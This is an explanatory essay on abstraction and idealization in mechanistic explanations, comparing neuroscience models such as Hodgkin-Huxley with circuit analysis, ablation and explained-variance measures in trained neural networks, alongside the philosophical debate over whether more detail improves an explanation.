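# Idealization and abstraction in mechanistic explanations of brains and trained networks

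## Mechanisms, omission, distortion and unexplained variance

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts and how they work together. Neuroscientists explain brains this way, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do the same for trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. All these explanations leave things out. An account of how people recognise faces leaves out most of the brain's molecules, and an account of how a language model finishes a sentence leaves out most of the model. Many accounts also treat some part as simpler than it is.

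Is a mechanistic explanation worse if it omits or distorts details, and when can someone still rely on it? The second question matters in practice for trained networks, because developers would like to use what they learn about a model's insides to decide whether the model is safe to release. Discussing both questions requires some vocabulary from philosophy and machine learning, and one formula from statistics.

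### Mechanism and phenomenon

A mechanism is the set of parts whose organized activities produce a phenomenon, which is the behaviour or capacity that someone sets out to explain. In a mantel clock, the phenomenon is the steady movement of the hands round the dial. A wound spring pushes on a train of gears, and a pendulum lets one tooth of the last gear pass at each swing, so the gears turn the hands at a steady rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a similar minimal definition, which philosophers have broadly adopted after years of competing ones.

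A mechanism's organization matters as much as its parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a mantle clock, which will probably stop if two of its gears are swapped, with a pile of sand, which weighs the same after two of its grains are swapped.

Philosophers call an explanation etiological if it cites earlier causes, and constitutive if it explains what a whole does by what its parts do. An etiological explanation of why a clock's hands turn is that somebody wound it last night, and a constitutive one describes how the spring, gears and pendulum work. For a language model, the history of its training is etiological, while an account of what its parts do as it runs is constitutive. A "phenomenal model" gives a system's inputs and outputs but none of the workings in between. With such a model of a clock, someone who knows only that the minute hand goes round once an hour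 can predict its position perfectly without either kind of explanation.

The choice of phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. The length of a clock's pendulum is relevant to timekeeping because changing it would change the rate. The colour of the case is irrelevant to timekeeping, but it would be relevant to explaining why the clock suits the room. Philosophers disagree about how much relevant detail a good explanation needs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, among those who object to what they see as too much emphasis on such detail.

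### Abstraction and idealization

A neuron in the brain receives signals from other neurons and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when their combined effect is strong enough. Suppose a neuron fires 12 spikes in half a second, and a neuroscientist writes down "24 spikes per second". This description is true, but it leaves out when each spike came and which molecules in the cell membrane produced it. Leaving out details without saying anything false is called abstraction.

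Suppose the neuroscientist models the neuron as a perfect adder, which multiplies each input by a fixed strength and sums the results to get the firing rate. If input A alone produces 10 spikes per second and input B alone produces 20, the model gives 30 for both together. If both inputs were a hundred times stronger, it would give 3,000, which is faster than a real neuron can fire because the cell needs a short recovery after every spike. With enough inhibition, the model gives a negative rate, which is impossible. The neuroscientist knows this and may use the model anyway, because a sum is easy to fit to data and reason about, and it may be close to the real rate over a modest range of inputs. Describing a system in a way known to be inaccurate, for some benefit, is called idealization. The frictionless plane is a familiar example from physics.

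Writers on scientific models often don't separate abstraction (omission) from idealization (distortion), and a single model can involve both. The perfect adder omits spike timing because it works with firing rates, and it also misdescribes how inputs combine. The difference can be slight. "24 spikes per second" is an abstraction, but "24 evenly spaced spikes per second" is an idealization if the spikes in fact came in bursts. Still, the two need different checks. For an omission, the question is whether the missing detail makes a difference to the phenomenon, and for a distortion, it is how large the error becomes in the conditions where someone means to use the model.

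### What a trained network is

An artificial neuron is close to the perfect adder. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. With weights 0.5 and −3, inputs 2 and 1 give a sum of −2 and an output of 0, while inputs 4 and 0 give a sum of 2 and an output of 2. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the outputs, called activations, are computed anew for each input. A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side and pass their activations to the next layer.

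Training sets a network's weights by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them over an enormous number of examples to reduce its errors. The finished network may have billions of weights, with no documentation of what any of them is for.

Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes for non-specialists. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to more than 100 in current models. Each layer contains several attention heads, 12 of them in the small version of GPT-2, and a block of artificial neurons of the kind just described. The block works on each token's list separately. An attention head moves information between tokens, in roughly these steps:

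1. From each token's list, the head computes three shorter lists with its own learned weights: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on. The better the match, the higher the attention score.
3. It adds up the values of those tokens, each in proportion to its score, and uses the total to update the first token's list.

No component overwrites what came before. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so that for a model with L layers

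final total = starting list + (attention output + neuron-block output), summed over layers 1 to L.

This is what makes it feasible to study a transformer piece by piece. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, one can split the model's computation into separate contributions from separate components. (They drop a rescaling step from the equation to keep it simple, which is a small abstraction of their own.)

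### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a trained network's parts and connections that researchers credit with producing one behaviour. One of the best known completes repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a language model tends to continue with C. Barez and colleagues describe how this works in a small transformer with two layers and no neuron blocks. A head in the first layer copies information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of C carries information about B. A head in the second layer, working at the second B, matches B against this copied information, finds the position of C and raises the probability of C as the next token. The phenomenon is the completion of the sequence, the two kinds of head are the parts, and the account is constitutive. In larger models, the same behaviour involves more components.

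Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue on similar grounds that the field seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. But the field's own terms are looser. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "circuit" for any small selection of parts and links that achieves nearly all, or at least a good part, of the whole model's performance on a given task. They accept that the result depends on the method, since a different way of dividing the network or measuring performance may produce a different circuit. It is safest to treat a circuit as a proposed description of a mechanism.

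Circuits simplify models in both of the ways distinguished above. A circuit that lists a few attention heads and omits the others is an abstraction. Some methods also replace the model's neuron blocks with more readable units, then trace the circuit in this substitute. Because the substitute only approximates the original, the resulting circuit is an idealization.

To find out whether a part matters, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its activity with a fixed or resampled value, and see what changes. Suppose a head's output is 9, 10 and 11 on three prompts. Zero ablation sets it to 0 every time. Mean ablation sets it to 10, the average. Resampling ablation uses the value from another prompt, such as 11 instead of 9. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a head's output as an average plus a variation around it, so zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation.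 If later layers depend only on a steady signal of about 10, zero ablation will do damage and mean ablation will do almost none. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the choice of ablation method can change which circuit a search recovers from the same model.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a network with sixteen attention heads that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. The researchers set each head to zero in turn and measured how far the network's preference for one class over another fell, averaging over five separately trained copies. The two largest drops were 1.49 and 1.47. But twelve of the sixteen heads had effects distinguishable from noise, so an explanation naming only the top two would omit ten heads that also contribute.

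Researchers can ablate a circuit to test whether a behaviour depends on it, or ablate the rest of the network to test whether the circuit is sufficient to produce it. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when the rest is ablated.

### Variance explained

How much does an account leave unexplained? The usual measure compares the account's errors with the spread of the data:

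R² = 1 − (squared error ÷ total variance)

The mean squared error is the average squared gap between prediction and measurement. The variance is the average squared gap between each measurement and the average measurement. Dividing the mean squared error by the variance gives the fraction of variance unexplained. R² is one minus that fraction, or the share of variance explained.

The invented data below show one neuron's firing rate, in spikes per second, for five images, along with the predictions of two models. The average rate is 30.

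| Image | Measured rate | Squared gap from average | Model A | Squared error, A | Model B | Squared error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 400 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 400 | 40 | 100 | 30 | 400 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 400 | | 400 |

For both models, the fraction of variance unexplained is 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4, so R² is 0.6. A model that predicted 30 for every image would score 0, and a worse model would score below 0. A and B have the same score even though their errors are distributed differently. Model A is off by 10 on four images, while Model B is exactly right on four and badly wrong on the image that drives the neuron hardest.

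Explained variance has the advantage of not depending on units. Converting firing rates from spikes per second to spikes per minute multiplies both the squared errors and the total variance by 3,600, so the proportion explained stays the same. For this reason, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports explained variance instead of raw error. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations from a large set of learned patterns, using only a few at a time. In that paper, each activation was a list of 768 numbers, the autoencoder had 8,192 patterns, and the reconstructions explained 99.78% of the variance.

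### Remainders in activations and in behaviour

That 99.78% refers to activations, the numbers inside the network. It does not measure how well the network would do its job if it ran on the rebuilt activations. The unexplained remainder in activations can be large while the unexplained remainder in behaviour is small, or the reverse.

Suppose an activation consists of two unrelated numbers. The first is always 100 or −100, and later layers don't use it. The second is always 1 or −1 and determines whether the network outputs yes or no. Their variances are 10,000 and 1. An account that captures only the first number therefore explains 99.99% of the variance in activations but none of the behaviour, while one that captures only the second explains all of the behaviour but 0.01% of the variance.

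Variance in real networks can be nearly as concentrated, though the dominant part may still play a role in the computation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. A single direction holds about 99.9% of the variance at the layer they studied. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

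Researchers measure the remainder in behaviour by putting the rebuilt activations back into the network and recording its loss, which rises when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Delisle and Tan report the increase in loss as the "splice cost". Barez and colleagues give a relative version, loss recovery, which compares this increase with the increase caused by ablating the same activations. If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 8.0 after ablation and 3.5 with the rebuilt activations, the splice cost is 0.5 and the account recovers 4.5 of the 5.0 that ablation added, or 90%. Loss recovery is also an average over the text the researchers chose to test, and like Model B's score it can hide one large failure among many successes.

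A percentage means little until one knows what it is a percentage of. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of "behavioural variance", but they cite no measurement for that range, and their formula for unexplained variance applies to activations.

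## The philosophical argument that relevant detail improves an explanation

Much of the case for relevant detail comes from Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver 2006) begins with models that predict well but explain nothing. A slide rule multiplies numbers correctly using logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way. A rooster's daily rhythm predicts the sunrise but doesn't explain it.

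Craver gives a practical reason for wanting more than prediction. A person who knows the mechanism can work out what a system will do when something about it changes, and so has more control over it. His example is the psychologist Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. When the tube had a small trap in its floor, three of seven animals learned to push from the end furthest from the peanut. Povinelli then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and couldn't catch anything, and they kept using the far end. They had apparently learned a rule without learning why it worked. This is decent evidence that knowing something about a mechanism is better than knowing nothing, but philosophers disagree about whether the tenth detail is worth as much as the first.

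### From sketch to complete model

Craver puts models on a scale, with mechanism sketches near the bottom. A sketch describes some of a mechanism's parts and activities but leaves gaps. Modelers can mark these gaps with question marks or empty boxes, or hide them with what Craver calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" or "inhibit", which name a job without explaining how it is done. Filler terms are harmless as long as everyone remembers that they are placeholders or can replace them with something well understood, but people who forget this have only the illusion of understanding.

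The ideally complete model is at the top and includes every part, property, activity and organizational feature relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. A purely phenomenal model is the sketchiest. Mechanism schemata are in between and abstract from the particulars to varying degrees.

Craver has another scale for whether a model is right. A "how-possibly" model describes parts that could produce the phenomenon if they existed, and a "how-actually" model describes the parts that do produce it. A model can rank high on detail and low on this scale, since all of its details may be wrong.

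In the 2006 paper, Craver counts only relevant features towards completeness, and he holds that relevance is objective once someone has fixed the question. He also thinks that few if any models are ideally complete, and that an ideally complete model would be useless for prediction and "utterly unilluminating" to human beings.

His 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* adds a test of relevance called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part can change the behaviour and triggering the behaviour can change what the part does. Sodium channels, the pores through which sodium enters a neuron, meet both conditions because blocking them abolishes the spike and making the neuron spike opens them.

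### The mapping requirement and its two wordings

In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver proposed a minimum that a model must meet to explain anything, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. The variables in the model must correspond to parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those parts. A model that treats a neuron as a perfect adder is inaccurate, but it can meet this requirement because its inputs stand for signals from other neurons and its weights stand for the strengths of real connections. A curve with ten arbitrary constants, fitted to the neuron's firing rates, would not meet it.

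The requirement has two wordings with different meanings. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, write that a model explains "only if" a plausible mapping exists, which sets a threshold. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, writes that computational models have explanatory force "to the extent that" they describe the mechanisms responsible. This second wording makes explanatory force a matter of degree, and it suggests that a model with nine mapped variables explains more than a model with three.

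The two views don't divide neatly between Kaplan's own paper and his joint paper with Craver, because one line in the joint paper supports both. Ross (2015), a critic of the requirement, quotes the line, which says that models carry explanatory force "to the extent, and only to the extent" that they reveal aspects of a mechanism's causal structure, "however dimly". The phrase "however dimly" fits a threshold, since even a dim glimpse is enough to pass, while the rest of the line fits a sliding scale. A good part of the later quarrel stems from this ambiguity.

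### The nerve impulse as a test case

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the spike, or action potential, in the giant axon of the squid. An axon is the long fibre that carries a neuron's spikes. At rest, the inside of a typical neuron is 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During a spike the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and drops to below its resting level, and the cell is then hard to excite for a short while. Charged atoms, mainly of sodium and potassium, carry the current across the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote the total current as

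I = C·dV/dt + G_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + G_Na·m³·h·(V − V_Na) + G_leak·(V − V_leak)

V is the membrane voltage, measured from its resting level. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor with capacitance C. Each of the other terms is a conductance (how easily a kind of ion gets through) multiplied by a driving voltage (how far the membrane voltage is from the level at which that ion would stop flowing). G_K and G_Na are the maximum conductances for potassium and sodium, and the leak term combines the smaller currents of other ions.

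The remaining letters, n, m and h, stand for numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the maximum conductance is available. They vary with voltage and time. Each follows an equation of the form dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, and Hodgkin and Huxley chose the rates α and β to fit their recordings.

Hodgkin and Huxley had a physical picture in mind, in which potassium can pass only where four charged particles in the membrane have all moved into position. If n is the chance that any one of them is in position, the chance that all four are is n⁴. For sodium to pass, three activating particles must have moved to the inside, each with chance m, and an inactivating particle must be out of the way, which has chance h. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.6, then m³h is 0.075, and the membrane has 7.5% of its maximum sodium conductance. If m rises to 0.9 before h has changed, the conductance increases to about 44%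 of its maximum.

Hodgkin and Huxley derived the shape, size and threshold of the spike from the current equation, along with its speed along the axon, the period of reduced excitability and several other features. Craver nonetheless denies that the equations explain the action potential, and he cites Hodgkin and Huxley in support. They warned readers to take the equations as no more than "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability", and they thought equations of a very different form could have fitted the data equally well. They could have described sodium with a single variable, but they used two because that made the curves easier to fit. The recordings did not favour their moving particles over some other arrangement.

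On Craver's reading, the equations for n, m and h are phenomenal. They describe how the conductances change but not why, and a lookup table would have served as well. Hodgkin and Huxley also knew that ions flow through a membrane whose permeability changes, but Craver counts this as only a sketch of a mechanism, with "changes in permeability" as a filler term. The sketch took decades to fill in. Bertil Hille, one of the biophysicists who did the work, recalled that at the Biophysical Society's meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications. For Craver, the spike was explained only after biochemists had isolated the channels, which are proteins, and worked out their sequences.

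Levy (2014), in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, argues that Craver mistakes the model's deliberate abstraction from molecular detail for a gap. In Levy's view, the model explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined product of many small events in the membrane, so what matters is how many events occur at a given voltage and time, not the molecular machinery behind each one. Similarly, an account of gas pressure in terms of countless collisions leaves out the path of each molecule. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, challenges the historical evidence, arguing that Craver's side has misread the 1952 work and that the model is both causal and, in an important sense, explanatory.

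The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Craver grants that the currents explain the shape of the spike, and Levy does not claim that the equations reveal the molecules. They differ over what Hodgkin and Huxley set out to explain. If it was only the rise and fall of the voltage, the equations leave out little that matters, but if it was also the way the conductances change, they leave out the central part. Hodgkin and Huxley's own list of features to explain consists mostly of facts about voltage and current, but it also includes the changes in the membrane's resistance during a spike, and resistance is the inverse of conductance. The same equations may therefore be a sketch or an abstraction, depending on what they are meant to explain.

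### The charge that more details are better

If a model explains more when it reveals more about a mechanism, then any added detail about the mechanism seems to be an improvement. A model of the axon that listed every molecule would then be better than Hodgkin and Huxley's, and every published model in neuroscience would be a poor substitute for a much longer one. But scientists leave out most of what they know, and often seem to think a model is better for it. Critics such as Mazviita Chirimuuta, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice therefore see the mechanistic view as "an insistence on detail", in the words of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

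Craver denies that he ever held this view, and the 2006 paper supports his denial, since it discusses relevance and how unhelpful a complete model would be. But those remarks make it unclear in what sense a model is ideal if nobody should ever build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* raises this question about Craver's position and leaves it open.

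Craver and Kaplan gave a full reply in 2020. It has four steps.

1. A phenomenon to be explained is a contrast: why P happened rather than P′. "Why did the neuron fire?" is incomplete until someone says whether the alternative is silence, a slower spike or a burst of five.
2. A complete account of a mechanism contains all and only the factors relevant to that contrast. Craver and Kaplan call such an account Salmon-complete, after Wesley Salmon, whose 1984 theory of causal explanation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes as an influential precursor of the work on mechanisms.
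3. Adding a relevant detail makes a model a better explanation, other things being equal. Adding an irrelevant one doesn't.
4. Leaving out relevant details can still be sensible, because a leaner model may be easier to grasp, quicker to compute with or applicable to more cases. These are real virtues, but they are not explanatory ones.

Part of the sodium channel protein, for example, is a ball on a flexible chain. Soon after the channel opens, the ball swings into the pore and plugs it, which is roughly the role Hodgkin and Huxley gave their inactivating particle. Suppose an experimenter gives an axon a strong electrical stimulus and it fires, and we want to explain why it fired rather than stayed silent. The axon would still fire if the ball were cut off and the stimulus repeated, so the ball is irrelevant to this contrast. An explanation that mentions the stimulus, the opening of the channels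 and the inrush of sodium is no worse for omitting the ball.

The second question is why the spike was brief rather than drawn out. Without the ball, sodium keeps flowing in and the spike lasts longer. The axon is the same in both questions, but the ball is relevant to this contrast, so an account that omits it is incomplete.

The reply answers the crude charge and explains how Craver and Levy could disagree about the same equations. But on this view, an account of a mechanism can be judged complete only for a given contrast, and an account that is complete for the contrasts someone thought of may be badly incomplete for the next one. The fourth step is also more contentious than the others. Craver and Kaplan need it to keep the rule that relevant detail always helps, but a critic who thinks generality is part of what makes an explanation good has no reason to grant it.

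### What has the contrast, and where relevance stops

Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel accepted most of this reply in 2021 but found three problems in how Craver and Kaplan had set it up.

The Odd Ontology Problem is that axons produce spikes, and it is strange to say that an axon produces a spike-rather-than-silence, as if the world contained such things in addition to spikes. The Multiplication of Mechanisms Problem follows from this. If every contrast is a separate phenomenon with its own mechanism, then one spike in one axon has as many mechanisms as there are alternatives to compare it with. The Ontic Completeness Problem is that Craver and Kaplan apply the word "complete" to mechanisms themselves, and it is hard to see how a working axon, rather than a description of one, could be incomplete.

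Kohár and Krickel's remedy is to place the contrast in the question rather than in the world. The axon has one mechanism for its spike. To explain why P occurred rather than P′, one compares the mechanism for P with the mechanism for P′ and cites the differences. They borrow a measure of difference from computer science, edit distance, which counts the single changes needed to turn one thing into another. Turning "dogged" into "froggy", for instance, takes four. This is an improvement because it provides a way to find the relevant details as well as a name for them. But the relevant details still depend on which drawn-out spike one compares with the brief one, since a spike can drag on because the ball is missing or because something has blocked the potassium channels.

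They also take up a harder objection, which they call the "vertical" version of "more details are better". The examples so far added parts side by side, but one can also add detail about what each part is made of. The ball affects the length of the spike. It is a string of amino acids, and swapping some of them would stop it from fitting the pore, so the amino acids matter too, as do their atoms. If every relevant detail improves the explanation, the best explanation of a spike seems to be written in particle physics, and restricting the rule to relevant details has not helped.

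Everyone in this debate agrees that some lower-level detail is irrelevant to an explanation. Kohár and Krickel note that the activity of the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, is clearly relevant to spatial memory, while the interactions of quarks are clearly not. It is harder to say at what level details stop being relevant. One proposal is the philosopher James Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance, which holds that lower-level facts are irrelevant once the higher-level ones are fixed.

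### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, had already made a more general version of this complaint. She argues that the mechanists have no principle for telling good explanations from plainly bad ones. She supports this with four models of one phenomenon, a neuron's release of chemical transmitters at one end when transmitters reach it at the other.

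The textbook model tells of receptors that open when transmitters bind to them, sodium that rushes in, further channels that open along the cell, and calcium that enters at the far end and leads to the release. The other three go wrong in different ways:

- One traces the release to a slight vibration of the membrane, which always accompanies the binding of transmitters but has no effect on what follows. Franklin-Hall calls this a causation error.
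- Another cuts the neuron crosswise into four chunks. The first chunk changes state, which changes the second, and so on to the last, which releases the transmitters. Every statement in it is true, and the causes are real. This is a carving error.
- The last describes the whole process atom by atom, which is a zooming error.

Craver tries to rule out bad carving by listing the marks of a genuine part. Scientists should be able to detect it with several independent techniques and use it to change other things, and it should exist in normal conditions and have a stable cluster of properties. Franklin-Hall finds that quarter-neurons do well on all of these. An electron micrograph, for example, shows the density of material in each region of a cell, and the scientist decides where one part ends and the next begins. Mutual manipulability doesn't exclude quarter-neurons either, because changing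 a quarter-neuron's state changes transmitter release, and exposing the neuron to transmitters changes the quarter-neuron's state. Franklin-Hall compares defining good parts as those that scientists accept to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

The 2020 reply can answer part of Franklin-Hall's complaint by ruling out the quarter-neuron model, which leaves out channels that make a difference. Craver's practical standard also rules it out, because someone who knows only about four chunks cannot work out what tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, will do to the cell. But both arguments favour finer descriptions all the way down to atoms, so avoiding the carving error this way leads to the zooming error. Franklin-Hall calls this the stop problem. Many mechanists say that one should explain a system by its immediate parts and leave the parts of those parts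 for a separate explanation. She asks what they gain by stopping there, given that they thought the first step down was worth taking.

Her argument applies fairly strongly to trained networks. Biologists picked out a neuron's membranes and proteins for other reasons, but researchers have much more freedom in choosing a network's units, and the circuit they find varies with that choice.

### Showing that nothing is missing

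Even if philosophers settled what a complete account is, a scientist would still need a way to tell whether she had one. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, points out that mechanists demand completeness without specifying how anyone could demonstrate it. He proposes using simulation. Researchers build a mathematical model from the parts, properties and organization in their explanation, give the parameters realistic values, and see whether the phenomenon appears. If it does, the listed factors are sufficient to produce it. If it doesn't, either something is missing or one of the values is wrong.

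Simulation is a better check than asking whether an account feels finished, and it can reveal a gap that no one had suspected. But it tests only one half of Salmon-completeness. A successful simulation suggests that all the necessary factors are present, but it is little evidence that only those factors are, since a model with parts that contribute nothing will run just as well. A model can also produce a phenomenon in a different way from the real system. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations successfully reproduced spikes from measurements made with the voltage held fixed, yet Hodgkin and Huxley warned that quite different equations would probably have done as well.

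### The position since 2023

The most recent restatement from Craver's side, Siegel and Craver's *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (2023), claims less than the 2011 papers. Siegel and Craver say that a model meets 3M if it reveals some details of the underlying mechanism. They deny that 3M requires a model to describe all the details, or that it makes a model more explanatory the more details it describes. So 3M is now a threshold separating models that explain from models that merely redescribe. The claim that more detail improves an explanation remains only in the separate rule about relevant details.

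Siegel and Craver also limit where the threshold applies. Woodward and the philosopher Michael Rescorla had objected that 3M would rule out the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which people often use in explanations although it relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without referring to molecules. Siegel and Craver reply with the example of a balloon that pops while a girl is heating it with a hairdryer. The gas law helps explain why the balloon popped, because it relates the volume to the temperature that she raised. This is an etiological explanation, and 3M was never about those. The law can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only puts that fact into symbols. That question calls for a constitutive explanation, and therefore for some account of the molecules.

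This answers the objection about the gas law but doesn't solve the stop problem. Even a little information about the mechanism can pass the threshold, so the threshold doesn't help decide how much more detail to add.

Work on brain networks by Krickel and colleagues (2023) illustrates what the revised view permits. They consider explanations that cite the pattern of connections in a whole network, such as how many links separate one brain region from another, and use a model of Alzheimer's disease as their example. If such explanations were only sketches, researchers should want to replace descriptions of connections with descriptions of cells and molecules wherever they could. In practice they don't, and on the contrastive account they don't need to. If two brains differ in how their regions are connected, and that difference accounts for the difference in symptoms, a description of the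 connections may already contain everything relevant to the contrast.

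## The philosophical argument that omitting detail can improve an explanation

Some philosophers hold that omitting detail can improve an explanation, and they often use patterns of connection as examples. Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*, agree with Craver that mechanisms explain, but they think mechanists have put too much weight on specific facts about the parts. They argue that when a system behaves as it does because of which parts act on which, scientists do well to set aside what the parts are and study only the connections, with tools such as graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines.

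### Wiring without parts

Levy and Bechtel draw on research into network motifs, small wiring patterns that appear in living cells far more often than expected by chance. In one well-known motif, the feed-forward loop, gene X activates gene Y, and both act on gene Z. In a common version, Z switches on only while X is active and enough of Y's protein has built up.

Suppose a signal activates X, and Y's protein then covers half the remaining distance to its maximum every 30 minutes. Z needs Y to reach half its maximum. If the signal lasts 10 minutes, Y gets to only 21% and Z never switches on. If the signal lasts an hour, Z switches on after 30 minutes and switches off as soon as the signal ends, because X is no longer active. The loop therefore filters out brief signals, starts late on long ones and stops promptly. In general,

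delay = half-time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − threshold))

where the half-time is the 30 minutes and the threshold is the share of its maximum that Y must reach. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% doubles the delay to an hour.

Uri Alon's laboratory found a delay of this kind, about 20 minutes long, in the genes that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. But the derivation does not require X, Y and Z to be genes. An engineer could get the same behaviour from a capacitor that charges slowly and a switch that needs two voltages at once. Someone who knows the wiring can understand this behaviour in both the bacterium and the circuit, but she could learn nothing about the circuit from a list of bacterial proteins.

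A wiring diagram can omit what the parts are made of and still explain why Z starts late, but it has to include how each part combines its inputs. It can't explain why Z starts 30 minutes late rather than 60, because that depends on the half-time and the threshold, which the chemistry sets. The arrows alone don't quite explain even the late start. If Z needed either X or Y instead of both, the arrows would be the same, but Z would do nearly the opposite, switching on at once and staying on for a while after the signal ended, until Y had decayed.

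### Abstraction in a complete explanation

In *Mechanistic Abstraction*, Boone and Piccinini (2016) make the stronger claim that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation typically involves abstraction. Anyone who gives such an explanation has to pick out the right components, the right subset of their causal powers and the relations that organize them, and each choice leaves something out. A physiologist explaining the circulation of the blood treats a heart valve as one thing, although it contains many cells. She includes the heart's power to contract but not its power to make a thumping noise, and the order in which the chambers contract but not the heart's exact position in the chest.

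In Boone and Piccinini's view, an abstract description of the mechanism behind a general phenomenon is the correct description, as well as an easier one to read. Explaining how hearts pump, rather than how one heart pumped on a particular occasion, means describing what produces pumping in general, which is whatever its instances have in common.

Craver and Kaplan could accept nearly all of this, since they too leave out whatever is irrelevant. They disagree with their critics about relevant detail, such as the half-time of Y, which a biologist might omit so that her account covers more cells. Boone and Piccinini's argument doesn't settle this disagreement, because the details they remove make no difference to the general phenomenon.

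### Omission that adds information

In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Bradley gives a different account of why omitting detail seems to improve an explanation. Bradley argues that explanations get better only by becoming more informative, and that one statement is more informative than another if it entails the other but isn't entailed by it. Leaving out a detail usually makes a statement less informative, but leaving one out of the "if" part of a conditional makes the conditional more informative.

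Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. Some philosophers have used this case to argue that a good explanation leaves Bob out. Bradley divides the explanation into a basis, which gives the facts of the case, and a link, which connects those facts to the result:

| | With Bob | Without Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Bob coughed. | Someone coughed. |
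| Link | If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed. | If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed. |

The link is more informative without Bob, because the general link entails the one about Bob and also covers everyone else in the hall. The basis is more informative with Bob, since "Bob coughed" entails "someone coughed". The best explanation therefore combines the basis that mentions Bob with the link that doesn't. Both intuitions about the case are right, each about a different part of the explanation. The feed-forward loop fits this account well, because a statement about everything wired in a certain way is more informative than the same statement about one bacterium.

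Bradley also explains why some coarse explanations are worthless. In a joke of Molière's, a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". This explanation relies on the claim that substances with the power to cause sleep cause sleep, which is true by definition and so carries no information. Craver's warning about filler terms concerns much the same fault. A researcher would make this mistake if she explained a chatbot's refusals by a "refusal feature" that she had defined only as whatever makes the chatbot refuse.

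Another of Bradley's examples concerns a sealed glass that cracks when the water inside it boils. "The water was boiling" seems a better explanation than "molecule A hit the glass with great momentum", but this doesn't show that less detail is better. The statement about molecule A leaves out all the other molecules, so neither statement is a more detailed version of the other. A fair comparison would set "the water was boiling" against the positions and momenta of enough molecules to guarantee boiling, and Bradley sees no reason to think the longer account worse. The same caution applies to comparing explanations of a network, since an exact account of two attention heads is not a more detailed version of a rough account of the whole model.

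The argument is weaker when applied to the basis. If information always helps, a basis can never contain too much, and Bradley accepts that it should go all the way down to fundamental physics. He even holds that the explanation of Socrates' death by hemlock gains something from the fact that he held the cup in his left hand, which an objector might call irrelevant. Suppose someone believes in a god called Dexter, who gives the antidote to anyone drinking with the right hand. Knowing that Socrates was right-handed, this person can't understand why he died until she hears that he used his left. For any fact, some set of background beliefs would make it the one a person needs to understand what happened.

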